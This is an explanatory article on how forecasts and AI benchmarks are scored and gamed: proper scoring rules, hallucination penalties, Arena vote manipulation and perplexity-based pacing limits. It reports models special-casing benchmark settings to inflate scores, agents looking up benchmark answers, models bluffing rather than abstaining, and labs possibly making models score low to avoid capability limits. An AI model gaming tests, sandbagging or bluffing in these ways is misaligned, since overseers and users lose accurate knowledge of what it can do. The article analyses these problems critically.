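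For temperature, pressure and rainfall, ECMWF divides the past 20 years of weather for each place and time of year into five equally likely ranges, from the coldest fifth to the hottest, for example. Each team states the probability of each range. ECMWF adds these up from the bottom to get the chance of landing in the lowest range, the lowest two, and so on. The penalty, called the ranked probability score or RPS, is the sum of the squared differences between these running totals and what happened. The skill score compares a team's penalty with that of someone who always gives each range 20 percent:

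RPSS = 1 − (forecast's RPS) / (RPS of the 20 percent forecast).

Suppose a team gives the five ranges probabilities of 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 percent, and the week turns out to be in the hottest fifth. The correct running totals are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the team's are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1. Its penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.57. A forecast of 20 percent for every range has a penalty of 1.20, so the team's skill score is 1 − 0.57/1.20, or about 0.53. If the week had been in the coldest fifth, the team's penalty would have been 1.97 and its score about −0.64. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that does only as well as the historical averages scores 0.

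The rules limit several familiar ways of gaming the ranking. To be ranked for a whole 13-week season, a team must submit forecasts every week with the same model, so it can't switch to a better one halfway through. Withdrawn models remain visible. Anyone can download the scoring code, and ECMWF releases the forecasts at the end of each season, so outsiders can check old results without a private archive like ForecastWatch's.

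ECMWF ranks each team by its best model, so a team that enters several benefits from whichever is luckiest. A bond issuer gets a similar advantage by approaching three rating agencies, but it can hide the ratings it rejects. Here, anyone can see how many models a team entered and how the others did.

ECMWF also lets teams email missing forecasts, according to its *Advisory Board Meeting #6 Summary of results* (2026). This sensibly allows for technical failures, but a team that sent its forecast after day 5 could have read everyone else's first, so the exception needs a firm deadline. The board also asked for a warning that no single metric can fully describe a model's performance. In its draft, ECMWF cautions that a global average gives little information about particular regions or uses.

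ECMWF has conflicts of interest of its own. Its AI model, AIFS, competes in the Quest and was among the top scorers in the winter of 2025–26, according to ECMWF's *Awards Webinars*. A Microsoft employee sits on the advisory board. ECMWF bases most of the scores on ERA5, its own reconstruction of past weather, which could slightly favour models that share its biases. It also compares the forecasts with other organisations' records, but these comparisons don't affect the ranking. A team that suspects ERA5 lowered its rank can download the season's forecasts and score them against a different record.

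## Which metrics reward honest answers

ECMWF's contest adds up squared gaps between forecast and outcome. The idea goes back to Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who asked in a short 1950 article how to mark a forecast such as "a 30 percent chance of rain". Let f be the forecast, and let o be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty, which forecasters now call the Brier score, is

(f − o)².

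Say the true chance of rain is 0.3 and the forecaster knows it. Forecasting 0.3 gives an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Forecasting 0.5 gives 0.25, rain or shine. For any true chance p,

expected penalty = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term doesn't depend on the forecast. The second term is zero only if f equals p, so the honest forecast always has the lowest expected penalty. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

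Some sensible-looking rules aren't proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between f and o, rather than its square, the honest forecast of 0.3 would have an expected penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of 0 would have only 0.30. Forecasters scored this way would do best to report any probability below one half as zero.

### Overstated chances of rain

People who use a weather app remember when rain ruins a picnic after a forecast of a 5 percent chance, but hardly notice when predicted rain doesn't arrive. Because they judge forecasts this way rather than by Brier scores, a commercial forecaster has a reason to exaggerate small chances of rain.

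Bickel and Kim found signs of this in a 2008 study of The Weather Channel's forecasts, which covered 14 months and 42 places in the United States. Near-term forecasts between 40 and 90 percent were about right. But the Channel overstated the chance of rain overall, especially from April to September, and its forecasts below 30 percent were unreliable. Bickel and Kim traced the errors at the extremes to the Channel's forecasting procedure, so their figures alone don't prove a commercial motive. Nate Silver's 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise* reports that when the Channel gave a 20 percent chance of rain, it rained about 5 percent of the time.

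If the true chance of rain is 5 percent, forecasting 20 percent raises the expected Brier penalty from 0.0475 to 0.07, an increase of almost half. The exaggeration also keeps users from deciding for themselves how much risk to accept. Someone who minds a soaking nine times as much as carrying an unneeded umbrella should take one whenever the chance of rain is above 10 percent. Given the inflated forecast, this person would carry an umbrella that the true chance doesn't justify.

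### What a prize for first place does

A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if forecasters care about the score itself, because a forecaster who cares about coming first may do better by exaggerating.

In the earlier example, where the chance of rain is 0.3, suppose ten rivals all forecast 0.3. An eleventh forecaster who also says 0.3 ties for first and, if a random draw settles the tie, wins about 9 percent of the time. If the eleventh says 0 instead, they win outright on a dry day, with a penalty of 0 against the rivals' 0.09. That happens 70 percent of the time, even though forecasting 0 raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30.

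A longer contest makes that gamble hopeless, but milder exaggeration still improves the chance of winning. Over 100 such days, a forecaster who always says 0.29 beats the ten who say 0.3 if it rains on 29 days or fewer, which has a probability of about 46 percent. Saying 0.29 raises the expected penalty by only 0.0001 a day. Real rivals disagree with one another, so the gain would usually be smaller. A forecast of 0.29 is also barely misleading, and the serious distortion occurs in short contests.

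Witkowski and colleagues designed contests that restore honesty in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, first published in 2018. They replace the automatic win with a lottery in which a better score improves the odds. If a forecaster's score is 1 minus the Brier penalty and there are n forecasters, then

chance of winning = (1 + own score − rivals' average score) / n.

The eleventh forecaster now has a 9.1 percent chance of winning by saying 0.3 and an 8.3 percent chance by saying 0, so lying no longer improves the odds. The drawback is that the best forecaster often loses. For a series of events, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of the prize then approaches certainty as the number of events grows. Honesty remains the best strategy in that version only if learning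 about one event wouldn't change anyone's forecast of another, a condition that the weather in neighbouring towns is unlikely to meet.

ECMWF ranks its teams without a lottery, so the temptation remains, though 13 weeks of forecasts over much of the globe leave little room for luck. Its ranking does largely avoid another distortion, because it divides a team's total penalty for the season by the total for a forecast of 20 percent for every range. That 20 percent forecast has a penalty of 1.20 if the week lands in the hottest or coldest fifth, but only 0.40 if it lands in the middle one. If ECMWF instead took a separate skill score for each forecast and averaged them, the same penalty would count three times as much in the middle fifth as in the hottest or coldest, and teams would gain by shading their forecasts towards the middle.

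### When an AI model should say it doesn't know

Most AI benchmarks use a much cruder rule and count only right answers, so a model can expect a higher score if it guesses, even when it is only 2 percent sure. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, cites an argument by Kalai and others that such marking helps explain why models hallucinate, or state falsehoods with confidence. Developers tune their models to do well on tests that reward bluffing.

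A penalty for errors changes this. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong one cost k points, and an abstention earn 0. A model whose chance of being right is p expects p − k(1 − p) points from answering, which is above zero only if

p > k / (1 + k).

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points, and declining to answer scores zero. With k = 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50 percent sure, with k = 3 more than 75 percent, and with k = 9 more than 90 percent. No single value suits everyone. A screenwriter looking for ideas might want k near zero, while a pharmacist checking a dose might want it well above nine. Whatever the value, the scorer ought to tell the model what it is.

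Even a well-chosen penalty shows only whether a model's confidence is above or below the threshold for answering. When k = 1, a model answers whether its confidence is 51 percent or 99 percent. A scorer could learn more by asking for a probability with every answer and applying the Brier score. The user could then choose the threshold.

### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience uses k = 1. The first version, from November 2025, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A program drew them from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous and easy ones. The models answer without search tools and are told that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the marker because it agreed with human markers more closely than the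 alternatives they tried, though this meant a Google model was marking competitors' models.

The main score is

Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get right:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (all questions − correct).

The penalty changed the ranking a great deal. GPT-5 at high effort tied for the highest accuracy, at 39 percent, but its hallucination rate of 81 percent brought its index down to about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus got only 36 percent right but had the highest index, 4.8, because it more often declined to answer instead of answering incorrectly. Claude 4.5 Haiku got just 16 percent right, but its hallucination rate of 26 percent was low enough to put it above GPT-5 on the index.

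Jackson and colleagues admit that a model refusing every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36. No model came close to doing this, since even the most cautious one attempted 42 percent of the questions. But that hypothetical result shows that the index measures something narrower than usefulness, so a buyer should also look at accuracy.

Large differences remained a year later. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. In November the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort was 59 percent. Yet only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate on the same test, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Reporting accuracy alone would have made GPT-6.2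 Astra look like one of the most reliable models for factual questions.

The 59 percent is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, not among all the answers it gave. If a model with that rate gets 60 questions in 100 right, it answers about 24 wrongly and declines to answer 16, so about 28 percent of its answers are wrong. Its Omniscience Index would be 36. A model with a hallucination rate of 4 percent could match that score with only 39 right answers.

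The Intelligence Index instead gives accuracy twice the weight of avoiding confident errors, 10 percent against 5. If that second measure is simply 100 minus the hallucination rate, the penalty for guessing depends on how much a model knows. Take a model with 60 right answers, 20 wrong and 20 blank. One more right answer in place of a blank adds only 0.036 points to its overall index, because it raises accuracy but also raises the hallucination rate, which becomes 20 mistakes out of 39 questions instead of 40. One more wrong answer subtracts 0.125 points. To maximize its score, the model should therefore answer only when it is at least 78 percent sure, while a weaker model with 30 right, 35 wrong and 35 blank should answer when it is at least 53 percent sure. Probably nobody intended this difference, and a fixed penalty would be easier to explain.

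### What users' votes reward

Arena has no answer key, so its visitors decide what an error costs. Imagine that one model admits it doesn't know something and the other makes up an answer. If the visitor prefers a confident answer unless they notice that it is false, the bluff wins whenever they don't notice. With a chance p of being right by luck and a chance d that the visitor catches a false answer, the bluff wins with probability

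1 − (1 − p)d.

If a bluff has a 20 percent chance of being right and visitors catch 30 percent of false answers, the bluff beats an honest answer 76 percent of the time. If visitors catch fewer than half of all false answers, bluffing beats honesty even for a model that is certain to be wrong. Visitors may catch few false answers to factual questions, because many people ask a chatbot about things they don't know. They should catch more in code, which they can run.

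Votes also respond to presentation. *Does Style Matter?*, a 2024 post by Arena's researchers, reports that length had the largest effect of the style features they studied, with longer answers doing better. Arena's style adjustment corrects for some of this, but it can't correct for a short, plain falsehood that the visitor believed.

Whether people find an answer clear or a joke funny is worth measuring, and votes measure it more directly than an answer key could. But a hospital or law firm shouldn't treat a high rank from those votes as evidence that a model's facts are right.

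### How weights shape a composite score

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its president called a generational leap. It scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, the same as its predecessor. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) acknowledged "distinct stories" across the company's two main indexes, since on its Coding Agent Index the new model matched Anthropic's Fable 5 at less than half the cost per task. Both results can be right, because the general index covers a wider range of work and its average can hide a large gain in one kind of task.

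The argument had consequences in South Korea, where the government had used the index in a competition to choose national AI models. According to the Korean news report *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?* (서, 2026), Motif Technologies scored highest of the entrants on the index, with 47, but lost the overall evaluation amid accusations that it had tuned its model to benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra's flat score then prompted calls to reconsider how the next round would use the index.

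Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index the day after it published GPT-6 Astra's results. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions on which the best models had no room left to improve, and added tests of long office projects and long documents. By November, GPT-6 Astra's score had fallen to about 57. The model presumably hadn't become worse, so a buyer comparing scores from two dates needs to check that they come from the same version of the index.

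Dropping an exhausted test makes sense because it affects the ranking less than its published weight implies. If two tests have equal weight, and models score between 88 and 92 on the first and between 20 and 70 on the second, the first can move a model's average by at most 2 points and the second by 25. The second test therefore almost entirely determines the ranking.

Weights can also influence what developers build. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model developers as rivals who divide their investment between skills to win as many weighted comparisons as they can. In one example, two developers have very different technology, and the ranking gives one skill 65 percent of the weight and another 35 percent. Both developers end up about 14 times as strong in the skill with more weight. Raman and colleagues found a weaker effect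 in data from Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. Developers improved most where they lagged behind, but kept some of their own strengths. So badly chosen weights may do some harm beyond misleading an index's readers, though they probably won't make every model the same.

### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to

A test with a fair marking rule and sensible weights can still have a faulty answer key. The best-known case is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers quoted for years. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on it in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that around 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so an honest model can't score much above 93 percent. A higher score would be a bad sign, because the model would have to reproduce mistakes in the answer key.

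Evaluators can find and fix bad questions, but it is harder to establish validity, meaning that a test measures the quality it is named for. A model can fail a "reasoning" test made of school arithmetic problems by misreading the English, or pass it by recalling similar problems. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, and found recurring weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, chose their tasks and scored the answers. Only about 16 percent of the papers used statistical tests to compare models. In *BetterBench* (2024), Reuel and colleagues judged 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria and found that most neither reported statistical significance nor made their results easy to replicate.

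The missing statistics matter most near the top of a ranking. On a test of 200 independent questions, two models with true scores of 80 percent will typically differ by about 4 points by chance, so a 3-point lead that a vendor announces may not reflect a real difference. Better statistics would show this, but they can't show that arithmetic problems measure reasoning. To show that, a scorer needs evidence from outside the test, such as whether models that do well on it also do well at the work a buyer has in mind.

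### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In late 2026 the leading labs began to argue about a metric for a different purpose, deciding when to pause AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that no lab would cross until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

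A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Suppose it gave the next three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal, 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

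A language model's prediction loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the model gets the best expected loss by giving each token its true probability. Developers who want a low loss therefore have no reason to distort those probabilities. The loss can also be measured on any text, so it doesn't saturate the way MMLU did. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that it has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

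On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders backed limits on AI capability and called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as a limit.

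A limit on pre-training perplexity would be easy to game. A proper scoring rule gets honest answers from someone who wants a good score, but a lab facing a limit wants a bad one. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply to the proposal, summarises Kaplan's point that a lab could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker, at almost no cost. For example, if a model halves the probability of every sensible token and gives the rest to gibberish, its perplexity doubles, and the lab can reverse the change whenever it likes. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the more extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

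Perplexity also doesn't capture what a model learns after pretraining, when reinforcement learning has it practise tasks such as mathematics and coding and learn from the results. Kaplan's figures show how much this can add. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general scale of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, draws the same conclusion from OpenAI's graph, which shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though they were released almost three years apart.

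In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among reasoning models anyone can download, ability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as ability at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If closed models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity would at best halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that they do, and labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning if a cap left them no other way to improve. Kaplan worries that this could push labs towards the riskier stage of training, since Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to recent incidents in which models misbehaved.

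Per-token scores are hard to compare across labs because labs split text into tokens differently. Two models that predict a 1,000-character passage equally well might each have a total loss of 400. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the first has a loss of 1.6 per token and a perplexity of about 5, while the second has a loss of 2 and a perplexity of about 7.4. Dividing by characters instead gives 0.4 for both. A shared set of private texts would solve most of the remaining problems with comparing labs, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could assemble one fairly easily.

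They support the proposal despite its faults, preferably alongside limits on unused improvements in training methods. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures cover more of what people worry about, but his objection about gaming also applies to them. If a high score means having to stop, a vendor has a reason to score low on any metric, and it can train a model to do badly on an ability test.

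A limit therefore needs someone other than the lab to do the measuring. Larsen and colleagues suggest technical auditors who would read the training code and data, then briefly train the model further to bring out any ability the lab had hidden. The auditors might still struggle to decide what counts as cheating, because a lab may have good reasons to change how it splits text or what it trains a model to predict. They would also need access to the model from before reinforcement learning, which ordinary customers never get.

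## How vendors can raise scores without better products

Most vendors want high scores, although a lab that faces a limit on its models' abilities has a reason to score low. Vendors can raise their scores in several ways without improving the product. Much of the evidence comes from Arena, because outsiders have studied its votes closely. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by researchers at Cohere, Stanford, Princeton and other institutions, drew on about two million votes covering 243 models from 42 vendors between January 2024 and April 2025.

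### Picking the best of many variants

A vendor can test many versions of a model in private and release the one that scores best. To find out how common this was, researchers sampled 5,800 of Arena's anonymous contests between January and March 2025 and recorded how the models answered questions about their identity. They found 10 private variants from Google, none from academic labs, and 27 from Meta, which released its Llama 4 models shortly afterward. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate image leaderboard.

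LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denied any favouritism. It argued that any vendor could test as many variants as Arena had room for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models before release in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. LMArena also pointed out that its policy had been public since March 2024. That policy, published by LMSYS (2024), the research group behind Arena, did describe private tests and let vendors withdraw a model. But LMArena also promised to state explicitly in a future version that every vendor may test several variants, so some vendors may well not have known they could. Private tests were routine by then, and LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 of them, alongside 400 public models.

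Testing many variants and publishing the best result raises a vendor's score even if all the variants are equally good, because each score depends partly on which visitors happened to vote. Each of 27 equal variants has about a 97.4 percent chance of scoring less than 1.95 standard errors too high, so the chance that all 27 do is 0.974²⁷, or about one half. On average, the highest-scoring one is 2.0 standard errors too high. A bond issuer that approaches several rating agencies benefits in the same way.

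*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimated the gain from 27 variants at 45 points, using a sample of Arena votes in which the median model had only 163. That implies a standard error of about 22 points. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so the standard error would be about 9 points with 1,000 votes, Arena's current minimum for a private test.

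| Equal variants tested | Average luck in the best score, in standard errors | In Arena points, with 1,000 votes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 14 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 18 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 20 |

LMArena's own estimate was much lower, about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, but the two estimates nearly agree because the same arithmetic gives 12 points for that case. LMArena had more reason to object to the simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which put the gain at about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. The simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, and the researchers chose that figure themselves.

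They also ran a small experiment on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was noise, but a vendor that can choose which score to publish benefits from noise. The researchers then entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

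Real variants differ, so picking the best one is partly a real improvement. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 9. The best measured score will be about 35 points above the average variant's true score, of which about 26 points are real and 9 are luck. LMArena is right that fresh votes after release remove the luck, provided that the old votes don't stay in the total. The 26 points remain because visitors do prefer that variant, but a rival that could test only one version had no chance to select its best variant in the same way.

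A leaderboard overrates its leader even if every vendor enters just once, since the model in first place has probably been lucky as well as good. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this effect by repeatedly drawing a smaller random set of tasks, ranking the models again and measuring how far each new winner's score exceeds its score on the full test. It then reduces the result to account for the full test's larger size. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the two leaders were tied at 79.2 percent, an estimated 0.9 points or so too high. In 2025 the top score on that benchmark rose 13 times, seven of them by less than 0.9 points.

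### Entering the same model more than once

Even without private tests, a vendor can benefit from luck by publicly entering several nearly identical models and advertising whichever ranks highest. If ten vendors each enter one equally good model, each has a 10 percent chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36 percent.

Entering a copy of a model gives its vendor another chance at a high rank, which *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the lottery-ticket effect. The copy also changes the competition for every other model, which can help or hurt the vendor, but the paper proves that this second effect is small when there are enough models and votes. Copying therefore benefits the vendor of any model with a reasonable but uncertain chance of winning a ranking the vendor cares about. *Leaderboard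 Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's rank can also shift when someone enters copies of unrelated models, because wins and losses against those copies change its rivals' scores too.

Hays and colleagues estimated the gain by treating Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as correct and simulating new votes. Some models rose seven places or more with a single extra copy. The gains were largest in specialised rankings such as coding, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average, and much smaller in the main text ranking. Models at the very top gained almost nothing.

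They propose making each vendor rank its own models in advance. No model may then score higher than one its vendor ranked above it. Suppose a vendor enters two copies and ranks copy A first. If A scores 1,210 and B scores 1,225, B's score drops to 1,210. If the scores are reversed, nothing changes. Either way, the vendor's best score is A's, so entering B doesn't help. The method works even if Arena can't tell which models are copies, and in the simulations it nearly eliminated the gain.

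This method can still lower a good model's score if the vendor mistakenly ranks a bad one above it. Hays and colleagues suggest ignoring the vendor's order wherever the votes clearly contradict it. A vendor may also have a reason to lie. If its second-best model could win the ranking of freely downloadable models, the vendor may rank it first so that another model's unlucky score can't pull it down. And a vendor that enters its copies one after another can wait until one does well before deciding where to rank it.

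### Training on the test

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can be accidental or deliberate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) proposes measuring a leaderboard's vulnerability by the number of its test sets a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. Suppose a leaderboard averages ten benchmarks and a model trails the leader by 2 points. The model needs just over 20 extra points in total, so gaining a little over 10 points on each of two benchmarks would put it first.

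Vendors can prepare for Arena, though it should be harder because visitors type whatever they like. People often ask the same things, so a vendor with one month's requests knows some of the next month's. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined 197,217 requests that Arena had sent to Cohere's models and found that about a fifth were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the requests from December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January, or 9 percent counting close matches.

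Some vendors had far more of these requests than others. By the study's estimate, Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7 percent. One reason was that Arena showed some models much more often. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34 percent of a day's contests, while Reka, a small vendor, never got above 3.3 percent. Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though its code listed only 47 as retired. Another reason was that vendors running models on their own servers could keep every request, while those whose models ran elsewhere could ask Arena for only 20 percent of the data.

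LMArena answered that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also objected that open models made up 40.9 percent of the total, not the 8.8 percent it attributed to the study. But the study's figure of about 9 percent covered only fully open-source models. Including other downloadable models raises it to 38.6 percent, close to LMArena's figure.

To measure the effect of the data, the researchers trained three versions of a small model in the same way, except that Arena data made up 0, 30 or 70 percent of the training material. Another language model then compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests taken from Arena. The version without Arena data won 23.5 percent of the comparisons, the 30 percent version won 42.7 percent, and the 70 percent version won 49.9 percent. Their scores on MMLU,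 a general-knowledge exam, were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent respectively, so the Arena data had not made the model more knowledgeable.

LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an automatic judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would improve this much on Arena itself. The researchers had cited a 98.6 percent correlation between the two rankings, but that correlation comes from models in general and could easily not hold for a model trained on this kind of request. The experiment does show that training on Arena data can greatly improve performance on Arena-style requests. Google and OpenAI would each have had a reason to use the data this way, but the experiment doesn't show that either did.

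Evidence that vendors in general train for benchmarks is surprisingly weak. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' abilities from nine benchmarks that developers had likely optimised for and separately from ten others, and found no statistically significant difference. But 19 benchmarks may be too few to detect moderate gaming, and vendors could still be gaming particular tests.

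### Why vendors may train for tests anyway

Each vendor may benefit from training on the tests, even though all of them might prefer that nobody did. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a set of French and English language models, models this contamination as a game. A vendor gains according to how far its contamination exceeds its rivals' average, but it loses a fixed amount, some general ability, and a further penalty if it is caught. Suppose full contamination gains a vendor 10 points against clean rivals and loses it 8, including the expected penalty. A vendor that cheats alone then gains 2 points overall. If all vendors cheat, none has an advantage, and each is 8 points worse off than if all had stayed honest.

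A vendor can also raise its score within the rules by training on material that resembles the test but doesn't contain its questions. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, show why competition through such training may never reach a stable outcome. Suppose vendor A's model scores 80 and vendor B's scores 79, first place is worth $10 million, and B could overtake A by spending $1 million on training for the benchmark. B should spend the money, which gives A a reason to spend more too. If A spends so much that B gives up, A can then cut back, which gives B a reason to return.

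A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices that no player would want to change alone. Chen and colleagues prove that this contest has none whenever overtaking the model above costs less than the higher rank is worth. If there is an equilibrium, no developer trains specially for the benchmark and the ranking is correct. Their model simplifies real contests by assuming that luck doesn't affect scores and that developers know how good their rivals are.

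They recommend a remedy called tune-before-test, in which the scorer gives every model the same extra training on the benchmark's kind of task before testing it. Further training then helps much less, because each model is already close to the best score it can reach. In an experiment with five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on a test of understanding pronouns, as few as 18 extra training steps could have changed the ranking. After 3,000 shared steps, changing the ranking would have taken at least 384,668 extra steps. The last figure comes from extending a fitted curve far beyond the data, so it is best read only as a sign that the number is very large.

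The remedy would be expensive, and the scorer would need either the model's weights or a way to train it on the vendor's servers. The score would also measure how well the model works after further training, while a hospital that buys a model and uses it as is wants to know how well it works now.

Small gains have also become more valuable. In a November 2026 paper on how leaderboards steer investment, Raman and colleagues found that the gap between Arena's first and tenth models shrank by 53 percent between July 2024 and September 2026. The same 18 points of luck would therefore move a model past more rivals now. The paper also found that developers tend to improve most where they lag, by about 4.8 extra points for every 10 points behind the leader. This could reflect honest work on a weakness or training for the test, and the votes aren't enough to tell which. Raman and colleagues don't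 claim that the leaderboard caused the improvement.

Their data also suggests that a model doesn't need to rank first to be widely used. On OpenRouter, models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70 percent of the text. A vendor may care more about staying in that group than about beating one rival.

### Tuning to the judge's taste

Meta's Llama 4 is the best-known case of a vendor tuning a model to please the judges. In April 2025 Meta entered Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental on Arena, where it came second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* describes its answers as expressive and full of emojis. Users soon noticed that the public version didn't write like that. Meta had labelled its entry experimental, but many people had assumed it was the model they would be able to use.

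Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model "to optimize for human preference", according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests so people could judge the answers themselves, added the public version to its ranking and promised stricter rules. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later told an interviewer that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026). He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If one version scores 90 in maths and 70 in conversation, and another scores 75 and 85, a table that reports 90 and 85 shows a pair of scores that neither version achieved.

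Tuning a model to people's tastes isn't always gaming. LMArena told critics that helping models suit "millions of people's preferences" was positive, The Decoder reported. This defence is reasonable when customers get the tuned model and share the tastes of LMArena's visitors. It doesn't apply to Llama 4, because the public got a different model from the tuned one.

### Faults in the marking

Some models exploit a flaw in the test to score well, even when nobody tells them to. In an experiment described in *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each revised programs repeatedly, keeping changes that improved a benchmark score. Their instructions didn't mention gaming the benchmark. Some of the resulting programs checked for the exact settings that the benchmark measured and ran highly tuned code for those. For other settings, the code was neglected,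 slow or wrong.

Repeated feedback can inflate scores more than picking the best of several ready-made variants. The paper's bound on the inflation grows with √(k/N), where k is the number of feedback rounds and N is the number of test items, so four times as many rounds could double the inflation. Quadrupling the number of equally good variants from 27 to 108 raises the best score's average inflation only from 2.0 to about 2.5 standard errors.

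Agent benchmarks are especially vulnerable to inflated scores because an agent can act on its surroundings. If an agent searches the web for the benchmark, as some did in Princeton's tests, a scorer that checks only the final answers may count the run as a success.

A vendor that runs the test itself can also choose a favourable set-up. Reiter (2025) describes how Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 model on SWE-bench Verified with a different set-up from OpenAI's and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter accepts that OpenAI's choices could perhaps be justified but considers its result gamed, because it was no longer comparable with other models' scores. Even if an independent scorer tests every model with the same set-up, that set-up may suit some models better than others.

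Scorers also make marking mistakes. In late 2026 Arena changed its measure of how reliably agents use a computer's command line, so that a session with no failed commands now counts in a model's favour. Many models' scores shifted, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, although the models hadn't changed. A vendor that had noticed the old rule could have tuned its agent to suit that rule.

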